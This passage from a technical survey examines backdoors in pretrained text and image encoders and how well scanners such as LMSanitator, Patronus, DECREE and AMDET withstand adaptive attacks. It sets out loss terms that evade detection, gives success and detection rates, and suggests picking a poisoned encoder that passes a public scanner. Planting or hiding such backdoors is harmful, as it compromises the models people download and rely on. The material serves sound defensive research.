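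Fine-tuning also shifts r and c away from the values the attacker chose. Suppose it halves the length of the target vector but leaves the noise unchanged, so r doubles. A tight backdoor with r = 0.1 would still work almost every time, while the success rate of one with r = 1/3 would fall from 98% to 84%. Spreading out the outputs uses up the margin that would otherwise protect the backdoor against fine-tuning. The scanners' developers have measured this trade-off on real encoders, as the next section describes.

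### Why a scanner needs assumptions

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no scanner can work in general without assumptions about the backdoor, which an attacker could try to violate. In their setting, an attacker may replace part of the training data with samples from another distribution. The detector receives the trained network and some clean data, and must decide whether the attacker replaced any of the training data.

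If the data can take infinitely many values, every detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and backdoor. This remains true even if the detector also sees the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. With finitely many values, the limit depends on how many there are. Pichler and colleagues calculate that universal detection is feasible only for the smallest tabular datasets, and not for ordinary images.

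In the theorem, the attacker chooses the backdoor after seeing the detector, as an adaptive attacker does. But the clean data can also vary to suit the attacker, and the backdoor that defeats a given detector may be of no practical use. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker, openly or implicitly, but accept that detection can work in specific settings. Encoder scanners therefore can't avoid relying on assumptions, and the useful question is how much an attacker has to give up to violate them.

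### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can detect

Cryptographers have proved a stronger kind of result, in which a single backdoor evades all efficient detectors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

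A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. Any efficient scanner would therefore flag tampered and honestly trained models at almost the same rate, so it could catch more of these backdoors only by raising more false alarms.

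Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier if the detector has only black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. The result doesn't restrict encoder scanners, which have the weights and compute gradients through them, because the backdoor in the proof isn't designed to be hidden from someone who reads the weights.

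With white-box access, the detector sees all the weights and the training data. Here Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability only for two simple types of network:

- **Random Fourier features.** The network has one hidden layer of random weights followed by cosine functions, and training adjusts only the output layer. The proof assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard. Cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on the same kind of problem.
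- **Random ReLU networks.** These also have one hidden layer of random weights, but replace negative values with zero instead of taking cosines. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which is the problem of noticing that random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

In both cases the attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Collins, Cumberland and Dunn (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the first type with ordinary scientific software, which shows that the attack needs no special cryptographic tools. They found no difference between clean and backdoored models in statistical tests, but such tests cannot establish undetectability, which rests on the proof.

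A backdoor can be undetectable without being useful. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that for the random Fourier features backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that are even stronger than the attacker's. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept, because real networks start from random weights but then train all their layers. They left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that training.

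*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. The proof assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. For language models, the proof also assumes a way of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

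The theorem compares an obfuscated backdoored network with an obfuscated clean one, so it assumes that honest developers obfuscate their networks too. But developers release BERT and CLIP as ordinary weights. A user who downloaded an encoder and found an obfuscated program inside would have good reason to reject it, even without knowing whether it contained a backdoor. This kind of obfuscation is also far too slow for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

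### How close the proofs come to trained encoders

Proving that a backdoored model looks like a clean one requires knowing what clean models look like. This is easy for random weights, because the designer chose their distribution, but trained weights have a complicated structure that nobody can describe exactly. Three papers from 2026 try to get around this problem.

Bogdanov and colleagues allow deep networks, but the first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses the input. The inputs must also be whole numbers in a limited range, and the remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Under these conditions, the backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing power would do little better than guessing. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m outputs, the detector's advantage is at most about √(m/n),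 ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof that only the attacker can exploit the backdoor needs the lattice assumption.

This backdoor also differs from the encoder attacks, which gather the output vectors of many inputs together. It lets the attacker change an input substantially while its output vector stays almost the same, so each input gets its own look-alike. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an attacker can hide a representation collapse. It also doesn't cover BERT, whose first layer is a trained table of word embeddings.

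*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* comes closest to covering models in common use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors in trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers. They don't know the distribution of clean weights, so they define one by adding random noise to the weights of a clean classifier. They prove that if sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient detector can reliably distinguish a backdoored classifier from a noisy clean one. On nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing classifier scanners had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

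The result is weaker because it uses a noisy version of the original classifier as the clean comparison. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would not naturally produce such noisy weights. Choudhary and colleagues reply in effect that the noise leaves the classifier's behaviour unchanged, so a fair scanner must pass the noisy version as clean. In their tests, the noisy version agreed with the original on between 97.2% and 99.97% of images. But a user who has the original weights can still see that someone altered them, and might sensibly refuse any model with unexplained noise. The theorem rules out a scanner that both accepts harmless noise and catches the backdoor, but it does not show that the tampering is undetectable.

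A more basic limitation for encoder scanning is that Choudhary and colleagues alter only the classifier's final fully connected layers, which come after the feature encoder. Someone who downloads just the encoder doesn't receive the altered layers. Eggen and colleagues also change only the final part of their ResNet and Vision Transformer classifiers, and they conjecture undetectability instead of proving it. They think a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which remains an open problem.

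These theorems show that no scanner can be complete for all neural networks. They don't cover BERT or CLIP encoders that were trained in the ordinary way and released without obfuscation, so whether a scanner could be complete for those remains open.

Attackers who plant backdoors through training examples alone face another limit. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the trigger rule enters training only through the examples' labels, the attacker cannot keep it hidden from a defender who has seen many triggers, the way a digital signature scheme hides its signing rule. If training can teach the rule to the attacker's model, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

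Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The encoder attacks of 2021 and 2022 also teach a trigger through examples, so similar reasoning plausibly applies to them. But the theorem is about a defender who reconstructs the trigger rule from examples they already have. Someone scanning a downloaded encoder has no examples, so they can find a backdoor hard to detect even if it would be easy to reconstruct from examples.

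### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if any backdoor can be made harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers, wrapping around at some maximum as a clock does, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

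Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) prove that similar methods neutralise any backdoor in a sufficiently accurate model if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. One theorem covers yes-or-no inputs whose labels depend mainly on a few strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. Others cover quantities that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. In the basic linear case, the defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features, but the bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of features. For polynomials, the error bound grows exponentially with the degree.

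The security assumption concerns only the task, which the attacker doesn't control, so these guarantees also hold against undetectable backdoors. But Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) show that some assumption about the task is necessary, and nobody has shown that sentiment or spam labels are close to a simple function of the words in a text. The method also corrects predictions for one particular task, while an encoder serves many and has no single set of correct answers, so at best each user would have to apply the method to the finished classifier.

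Simpler remedies have weaker guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse averaging a model's predictions over slightly altered copies of an input. This neutralises triggers that change the input by less than a known amount, but an attacker who knows the amount can use a larger trigger. They also prove that any neural network has an equivalent, somewhat larger version that gradient descent cannot change, so fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. However, a user who inspected the weights during fine-tuning would notice that they were not changing. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 1% of the training data cut the attack success rate from 60.8% to 21.9% for one classifier, but left it at 99% or more for two others.

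A defender can also try to detect triggered inputs while the system is running. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible against an attacker whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. They prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions, and also for decision trees of moderate size, which are easier to defend than to learn. For general circuits of moderate size, they use indistinguishability obfuscation to prove that no efficient defence works in every case. Transformer encoders are more like general circuits than decision trees, but the impossibility proof relies on obfuscated circuits, which ordinary training is not known to produce.

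## Adaptive tests run by the scanners' own authors

The researchers who built the four encoder scanners also tried to evade them. In most of these tests, they took an existing attack, added a term to its loss that penalises the property the scanner looks for, and retrained the encoder with different weights on that term. They measured how often the backdoor worked and how often the scanner found it. A scanner does well in such a test if the backdoor stops working before the scanner stops finding it.

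Wei and colleagues ran four tests against LMSanitator, and Zhao and colleagues designed three attacks on Patronus. Feng and colleagues tried one adaptive loss against DECREE, and Wang and colleagues tried one against AMDET.

### Fewer target vectors

The simplest test adds no loss term. Attackers on text encoders usually plant six or more target vectors, which gives LMSanitator more chances to find one. Wei and colleagues therefore planted only one or two. They used POR on four types of encoder, poisoned 30 encoders for each setting, and chose random dictionary words, or phrases of two or three such words, as triggers. LMSanitator's detection rates were:

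| Encoder | One vector, word | One vector, phrase | Two vectors, word | Two vectors, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 77% | 80% | 83% | 93% |
| RoBERTa-base | 97% | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| BERT-large | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT-base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The larger RoBERTa was the hardest to scan. LMSanitator detected 23 of the 30 encoders that had a single trigger word, compared with 28 of 30 in the main test, where each encoder had six POR triggers. Because each test had only 30 encoders, 23 detections are compatible with a true detection rate of about 59% to 88%, and even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a miss rate of one in ten.

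The limited number of search attempts may explain some of the misses. The search converges less easily on larger encoders, and a scan makes only 30 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a second set of 30 would miss the same share of encoders as the first, 23%, and the share that both sets missed would be

$$0.23 \times 0.23 \approx 0.05$$

Doubling the attempts would lengthen the scan from 16 minutes to about half an hour. The real gain could be smaller, because some encoders may be harder to search than others. Wei and colleagues recommend more attempts for large encoders, but each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. In the main test, LMSanitator wrongly flagged 7 of 60 clean RoBERTa-large encoders when it inspected the vector that POR poisons. Twice as many attempts could raise that false alarm rate from 12% to about 22%.

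The attacker gives up control over which label the trigger produces. With a single target vector in a two-label task, the trigger has roughly an even chance of producing the label the attacker doesn't want. Wei and colleagues don't report attack success rates for this test. Losing this control would matter less to an attacker who only wants to cause errors. In a balanced four-label task, a trigger that always produces the same label still causes errors on the three quarters of inputs that belong to other labels.

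AMDET seems less sensitive to the number of triggers. Wang and colleagues planted one to five triggers in CLIP's text encoder and found a recall of about 80%, which varied little with the number planted.

### Spreading out the triggered outputs

LMSanitator discards a candidate vector unless the outputs for different sentences are almost identical. To defeat this check, Wei and colleagues added a scattering loss to POR and BToP. The attacker then minimises

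$$\lambda_e L_e + \lambda_u L_u + \lambda_{sca} H$$

where H is the entropy that the scanner itself calculates, here taken over the outputs for a batch of triggered sentences. Lowering this entropy pushes the outputs apart. They poisoned 30 RoBERTa-base encoders at each weight, froze them, built classifiers that sort news articles into four topics, and averaged the results:

| Attack | Weight λ_sca | Accuracy on clean text | Attack success rate | Targetability | Detection rate |
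|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 1 | 92% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| POR | 5 | 90% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| POR | 6 | 89% | 78% | 38% | 50% |
| POR | 7 | 88% | 41% | 18% | 3% |
| POR | 10 | 85% | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| BToP | 10 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BToP | 60 | 87% | 99% | 91% | 93% |
| BToP | 70 | 87% | 86% | 52% | 63% |
| BToP | 80 | 85% | 32% | 14% | 0% |
| BToP | 100 | 82% | 17% | 9% | 0% |

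At the largest weights, the scanner finds nothing, but the backdoor hardly works any more. BToP's success rate is 17%, about the same as the classifier's error rate on clean articles.

The middle rows are harder to dismiss. For POR at a weight of 6, LMSanitator missed 15 of the 30 encoders, and the attack's average success rate across all 30 was 78%. Even if the attack worked every time on the 15 encoders that the scanner caught, it must have worked at least 56% of the time on average on the 15 it missed. The same reasoning for BToP at a weight of 70 gives at least 62% for the 11 missed encoders. The scanner may still have missed only the encoders with weaker backdoors.

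At a weight of 7, 29 of the 30 POR encoders passed the scan, with an average attack success rate of 41%. Some of those successes are ordinary mistakes, because any wrong label counts as a success and the classifiers got 12% of clean articles wrong. Still, most of the 41% probably comes from the backdoor. Such a backdoor would be no use to someone who needs a particular document misclassified, but it might be enough for a spammer who sends thousands of messages.

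Wei and colleagues stress the loss of targetability, noting that LMSanitator catches at least half of the POR encoders whenever targetability is 38% or more. This is correct for the weights they tried, but missing up to half of the working backdoors is a poor result for a scanner. Targetability also matters little in a two-label task such as spam filtering. The sweep used a four-label task, so it doesn't show how much a spammer would lose.

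The attack also lowers accuracy on clean text, by about three percentage points for POR at a weight of 6. A user who compares several encoders might notice the drop, but someone who downloads only one has nothing to compare it with.

In the toy model of random noise, an attacker could spread out the outputs a good deal before losing control. These results are less favourable to the attacker, because targetability dropped even faster than detection when the weight rose from 5 to 6. One reason may be that LMSanitator optimises its own soft prompt and can find a variant of the trigger whose outputs cluster more tightly than the planted trigger's. Wei and colleagues don't report how similar the triggered outputs were at each weight, so their sweep can't be placed on the toy model's scale.

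Feng and colleagues ran a similar test on image encoders. DECREE looks for a patch that makes images similar, so they added the average similarity of triggered images to BadEncoder's loss:

$$L_{attack} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),\,E(x'_q)\big)$$

Here E is the encoder, the x' are the N images in a batch with the trigger stamped on them, and α is the weight. They trained ten small encoders at each weight, with a photograph of a truck as the target. DECREE flags patch sizes below 0.1.

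| Weight α | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Average patch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| 1.0 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| 2.0 | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that it is very difficult to evade DECREE while keeping a high attack success rate, because the loss pulls every triggered image towards the truck while pushing the images away from one another. But an attack that sends 70% of triggered images to the attacker's chosen class is still serious, since chance would give about 10%.

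The sweep also has a gap around the threshold. The average patch size crosses it somewhere between the second and third rows. A straight line between them crosses it at a success rate of about 87%, though the real curve may bend either way. The published figures are averages, so they don't show how many of the ten encoders DECREE flagged at each weight. The second row averages 0.084, so some of its encoders could already have been above 0.1.

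At a threshold of 0.1, DECREE already flags 2 of 30 clean encoders of this type, and one clean encoder that Feng and colleagues show as an example scored 0.154. Raising the threshold enough to catch most encoders in the third row would therefore bring it close to the scores of clean ones.

### Keeping triggered outputs near clean ones

LMSanitator also relies on the trigger causing a large change in a sentence's output. Wei and colleagues tried to interfere with this part of the search in two ways, through the choice of trigger and through the loss.

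A trigger that is a common word may already occur in the defender's clean sentences. The output for such a sentence would then already lie at the target vector, and activating the backdoor again would hardly move it. Wei and colleagues sorted words by their frequency in the defender's text and used POR to poison 30 encoders of each type for each of three frequency groups. Common words made detection no harder. On RoBERTa-large, the detection rate was 77% for rare words (frequency below 1 in 10,000) and 93% for both moderately common and common ones. On the other three types of encoder, it was at least 97% for every group. Wei and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of rare words lie at the edge of the embedding space, so the search must cover more distance to reach them.

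The common-word test doesn't fully match the idea behind it. POR's training failed to converge when the trigger was a single common word, so Wei and colleagues combined common words into phrases. A phrase can be rare even if each of its words is common, in which case few of the defender's sentences would contain the trigger. The failure to converge may be more informative than the detection rates, because it suggests that the utility and effectiveness losses conflict when clean text often contains the trigger.

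On all four types of encoder, the detection rates for rare words also equal those for a single trigger word in the test of fewer target vectors. The two tests may therefore have used the same encoders. If so, the weak result on RoBERTa-large came from combining one target vector with a rare trigger word.

For the other approach, Wei and colleagues added a term that keeps triggered outputs close to clean ones:

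$$\lambda_e L_e + \lambda_u L_u + \lambda_{was}\, W\big(e^{f(x^*)},\, e^{f(x)}\big)$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. It requires positive values, so the formula first takes the exponential of each entry in the output vectors. The test again used 30 RoBERTa-base encoders per weight and the same news task.

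| Attack | Weight λ_was | Accuracy on clean text | Attack success rate | Targetability | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 0.1 | 92.2% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| POR | 0.2 | 91.8% | 98% | 91% | 97% |
| POR | 0.3 | 91.5% | 83% | 54% | 87% |
| POR | 0.4 | 91.8% | 40% | 28% | 60% |
| POR | 0.5 | 91.1% | 27% | 11% | 40% |
| POR | 1 | 91.9% | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| BToP | 1 | 88.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
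| BToP | 10 | 88.6% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| BToP | 100 | 88.5% | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| BToP | 1000 | 88.6% | 84% | 61% | 77% |

For POR, the Wasserstein term is worse at evading LMSanitator than the scattering loss. When the Wasserstein term had cut the attack's success rate to 40%, LMSanitator still detected 60% of the encoders. With the scattering loss, the success rate was similar, at 41%, but LMSanitator detected only 3% of the encoders. The Wasserstein term's advantage for the attacker is that it barely changes accuracy on clean text.

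With BToP at weights of 10 and 100, LMSanitator missed 5 of the 60 encoders, even though the backdoor worked on practically every input and targetability was 99%. It missed none at a weight of 1, and none of the 30 RoBERTa-base encoders with a BToP backdoor in the main test. The five misses could be chance, but these are the only settings in the two sweeps where encoders passed the scan with no visible loss in the backdoor's performance.

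Even a few misses matter when the attacker can run the scanner too. LMSanitator's code is public, so an attacker could scan several poisoned encoders and release only one that passed. A user's scan may use different sentences, so it might still catch that encoder. But a detection rate of 90% applies to a randomly chosen poisoned encoder, and may overstate the chance of catching one selected this way.

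The BToP sweep ends before the outcome is clear. At the largest weight, the attack still works 84% of the time and LMSanitator misses 7 of 30 encoders. Either figure could have fallen faster at larger weights. Wei and colleagues think BToP reacts less than POR to the Wasserstein term because the two attacks measure distance to the target vector differently.

### One attack for each aim of Patronus

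Zhao and colleagues wrote one penalty against each of the three aims of Patronus's search:

- a penalty on the distance between triggered and clean outputs
- a penalty that disperses the outputs of sentences with the same trigger
- a penalty that makes the outputs for different triggers alike.

They added each penalty to NeuBA and POR, poisoned the smaller BERT with single-token triggers, and fine-tuned it on four tasks: abusive tweets, news topics, restaurant ratings and spam. They first measured attack success without any defence, because detection matters only if the attack still works.

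NeuBA had a low success rate under all three penalties, but it was already weak on these tasks. In the main experiments, without a penalty, it succeeded on between 24% and 35% of triggered inputs. It is therefore hard to tell from the low rates how much the penalties weakened the attack.

POR is more informative because it normally survives fine-tuning. The penalties on distance and clustering stopped it from working, but it stayed effective under the penalty that made different triggers alike. With that penalty weighted at 0.7 and POR's stepped target vectors, the attack succeeded on 100% of news articles, 99.7% of restaurant reviews, 88% of tweets and 63% of emails. In the main experiments, ordinary POR reached 78% on news articles and 80% on reviews.

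The other two penalties failed partly because of how POR works. Its effectiveness loss still pulled triggered text towards target vectors that the attacker had fixed by hand. Each target was a single point far from normal outputs, so a penalty for leaving the clean region, or for gathering at one point, worked directly against that loss. An attack with different targets might not face the same conflict.

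Zhao and colleagues then ran Patronus only on the surviving attack. For both of POR's layouts of target vectors, it found all the triggers at some weights but only 75% at a weight of 0.7. In the main test, it had found nearly all single-token triggers in five rounds of searching.

Recall here is the share of triggers found, and Patronus needs only one trigger to flag an encoder, so a recall of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the encoders escaped. The reported percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, and the paper lists two sets of six single-token triggers. Each figure may therefore come from two encoders with six triggers each. In that case, a recall of 75% means that Patronus found nine triggers, at least three in each encoder, and would have flagged both. But two encoders are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

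Missing some triggers matters more when a user wants to repair the encoder and keep using it. Patronus can repair an encoder by inserting the triggers it found into training text and training the model to ignore them. Zhao and colleagues tested this at the penalty weight where the search had found 75% of the triggers. The attack's success rate on restaurant reviews fell from 99.7% to 6.0%, compared with 6.3% for a clean model. The repair seems to have worked despite the missed triggers, perhaps because the penalty had made the triggers so alike that unlearning some of them also weakened the rest.

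The surviving attack also gives the attacker less choice of label, which the success rates don't measure. As the triggers become more alike, more of them will produce the same label. In the extreme case, all six would share one target vector, and the attacker would have no more choice of label than in the LMSanitator test with fewer target vectors. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many labels the triggers still reached.

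### A penalty that made little difference to AMDET

AMDET relies mainly on the tokens of a triggered sentence becoming alike. Wang and colleagues added this similarity to the attacker's loss:

$$L_{backdoor} + \tau\, L_{benign} + \xi\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Sim}_X]$$

L_backdoor moves the encoder's output for triggered text toward the target, L_benign keeps its output for clean text unchanged, and Sim_X is the token similarity that AMDET measures. For each of three values of ξ, 75 backdoored models were trained.

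| Weight ξ | Attack success rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.45% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 96.00% |
| 1.0 | 97.5% | 97.14% |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of strong robustness. Detection held up, and the embedding that AMDET recovered still imitated the real trigger. At the largest penalty weight, the outputs for the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.87, compared with 0.89 without the penalty. So AMDET was apparently finding the planted backdoor rather than an unrelated weakness of the encoder.

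But the penalty may have been too weak. It was meant to make the tokens of triggered sentences less alike, and the paper doesn't report whether it did. If their similarity stayed near 0.8, AMDET was tested on much the same backdoor at all three weights. The scattering sweeps on LMSanitator and the sweep on DECREE continued until detection failed, which showed what the attacker had to give up. The AMDET sweep stopped while the attack still worked 97.5% of the time, so it doesn't show what an attacker would have to give up to evade AMDET.

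It is also possible that every backdoor needs the concentrated attention that makes the tokens alike, in which case no weight could help the attacker. Trying a larger weight would have tested this by showing whether the attack failed when the similarity fell.

The test also covers only one of AMDET's three criteria, although violating any one of them is enough to evade detection. The adaptive loss doesn't target the other two, which are the shift from the clean output and the curvature of the loss surface.

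### Accepted standards for adaptive tests

Researchers learned to run adaptive tests through repeated failures in a neighbouring field, defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that other researchers quickly refuted most papers that proposed a defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed them had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an adaptive attack must be carefully tuned to each defence.

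Their study shows that when developers fail to break their own defence, their attack may simply be too weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), on defences for chatbots, likewise argues that nobody should call a defence robust after testing it only against fixed attacks. Their study doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, however, and scanning an encoder for backdoors is a different problem from resisting altered inputs.

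*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how the defence works, and limited only by the threat model. The tests on the four encoder scanners meet the knowledge requirement, since each targets a property that the scanner measures. But the threat model lets the attacker change anything about the encoder's training, and the tests tried very few of the possible changes.

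Most of the tests add one fixed penalty to an existing attack and leave the rest unchanged. For example, the POR attacker still aims at vectors made of +1s and −1s, and the DECREE attacker still stamps a white square on each image. If such an attack fails, it may be because the penalty conflicts with the attack's original objective. This is especially likely for Patronus, where two of the three penalties directly opposed POR's choice of targets.

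The sweeps are also coarse. Feng and colleagues tried three weights above zero, and Wang and colleagues tried two. Wei and colleagues tried more, and found that raising the scattering loss weight from 5 to 7 changed POR from an attack that almost always succeeded and was almost always detected to a weak one that almost always escaped detection. When the outcome changes this fast, a few widely spaced weights can miss the one that works best for the attacker.

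The tests are also weak because their penalties act on the attacker's own trigger, while the scanners search for a substitute. DECREE's score depends on the smallest patch that gives different images similar embeddings, which may differ from the planted white square. LMSanitator checks the outputs produced by its own soft prompt. Making the planted trigger less suspicious doesn't necessarily change what these searches find, so tests that adjust only that trigger may underestimate what an attacker could do.

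A test of a different type of detector shows how to narrow this gap. SpecGuard monitors a language model while it runs, using a small draft model that proposes words for the large model to accept or reject. It treats a drop in acceptance as a sign of a backdoor. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes one attack that penalises changes in the model's behaviour in general, and another that trains directly against the draft model in use. In the direct attack, a mild penalty left the backdoor fully effective, and the detector still separated triggered from clean queries well, with a score of 0.92 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Heavier penalties brought detection close to guessing, but the attack success rate fell to 23%, then 6%, then zero. SpecGuard's developers also ran this test themselves, but it targets the signal that the deployed detector uses. None of the four encoder scanners' developers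 has run the equivalent test, in which the attacker trains the encoder against the results of the scanner's own search.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each image, because an attacker would use whichever works. A scanner's evaluation could similarly set the success rate that an attacker needs and report the lowest detection rate among all attacks that reach it. For POR on RoBERTa-base, LMSanitator's figure would be 3%, from the scattering loss, if the attacker needs a 40% success rate, and 50% if the attacker needs 75%. Wei and colleagues cite neither figure when they claim that their scanner is robust to adaptive attacks.

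The tests also cover each weakness separately. Wei and colleagues found that LMSanitator misses more backdoors on RoBERTa-large, but ran the scattering and Wasserstein sweeps only on RoBERTa-base. They didn't combine either loss with fewer target vectors. The effects of the two changes might add up, or the extra loss might destroy the backdoor sooner on a larger encoder, and the published results don't show which.

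Some of these gaps exist because poisoning many encoders takes a lot of computing time. The two LMSanitator sweeps needed 600 poisoned encoders. Wei and colleagues report that poisoning RoBERTa-base takes close to 25 minutes. At that rate, 600 encoders would take up to 250 hours on one graphics card, before any scanning. Researchers need many encoders to estimate an average, while an attacker can spend the same computing time looking for a single encoder that works and passes the scan.

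Other researchers have described the limits of their tests more cautiously. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), on a defence for systems that look up documents before answering, calls its attack "adaptive but minimal" and lists stronger ones that it didn't try. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), on a scanner for small sets of add-on weights, acknowledges that it assumes a non-adaptive attacker and leaves robustness to adaptive ones open. The tests on the four encoder scanners go further than that, but most of them could fairly be called "adaptive but minimal". The most thorough test, the scattering sweep on LMSanitator, is also the one in which the scanner missed the most backdoors that still worked.

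## Attack experiments on target vectors and poisoned layers

The scanners' developers mostly tested evasion by adding one penalty to an existing attack. Researchers trying to build stronger attacks made larger changes. Some replaced the hand-set target vectors with learned ones or with the vectors of ordinary images, and others planted the backdoor in the encoder's early layers. They wanted the backdoors to reach more labels or survive fine-tuning, and none of them tested their attack against an encoder scanner. Their experiments show how well the backdoors work, but whether a scanner would detect them can only be inferred from how the attacks and scanners are designed.

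### Learning the target vectors

In POR and NeuBA, the attacker picks the target vectors by hand, regardless of the encoder. *UOR* argues that such vectors can leave parts of the output space empty, so that some labels have no trigger. Its attack, also called UOR (for "uniform and universal output representations"), learns the vectors during training.

The attacker takes a set of clean texts and makes n poisoned copies of it, each with a different trigger word. Training treats these n + 1 sets as classes, pulling together the vectors of texts from the same set and pushing apart those from different sets. A second loss term keeps the vectors of clean texts in place, as in POR.

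The first term is essentially the contrastive loss that Patronus uses to search for triggers, and the two papers share three authors. UOR adjusts the weights to lower this loss for fixed trigger words, whereas Patronus searches for words that lower it in a model whose weights are fixed.

A variant, UOR-G, also chooses the trigger words, using gradient search over 5,000 rare whole words. The search must finish before backdoor training starts, because replacing a trigger later would discard the backdoor already tied to it.

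To measure how many labels an attacker can reach, *UOR* takes the success rate of the best trigger for each label and averages over the labels. A label that no trigger reaches counts as zero. These are the scores for fine-tuned BERT classifiers:

| Task | Labels | Triggers | NeuBA | POR-2 | UOR | UOR-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 4 | 6 | 43% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Yelp ratings | 5 | 6 | 30% | 37% | 74% | 78% |
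| Yahoo question topics | 10 | 15 | 27% | 24% | 43% | 76% |
| DBpedia topics | 14 | 15 | 4% | 34% | 53% | 75% |

On Yelp, the gain comes entirely from the layout. The average trigger succeeded 97% of the time with POR-2 and 95% with UOR, but POR-2's triggers mapped to fewer labels. On Yahoo, the triggers also became more reliable, and their success rate rose from 37% with POR-2 to 56% with UOR and 94% with UOR-G. Accuracy on clean text stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the clean encoder's on all eleven tasks.

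Spacing the target vectors evenly doesn't guarantee that the triggers will reach every label, because the boundaries between labels depend on the user's classifier. On a two-label task with abusive tweets, UOR's three triggers worked 99% of the time but all produced the same label. UOR-G reached both labels on that task, but its triggers worked only 75% of the time on average.

*UOR* reports tests against three defences. One of them, ONION, deletes words that make a sentence less fluent. On film reviews, it cut the average trigger's success rate to 63% for UOR but only to 94% for UOR-G, and it lowered accuracy on clean reviews from about 92% to 78%. The attack inserts each trigger three times, so deleting one copy may not make the sentence more fluent. The other two defences, resetting the top of the encoder and pruning its neurons, did not stop the attack either. None of the three scans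 an encoder for backdoors. LMSanitator came out in the same year as UOR. Zhao and colleagues cite UOR but tested Patronus only on NeuBA and POR.

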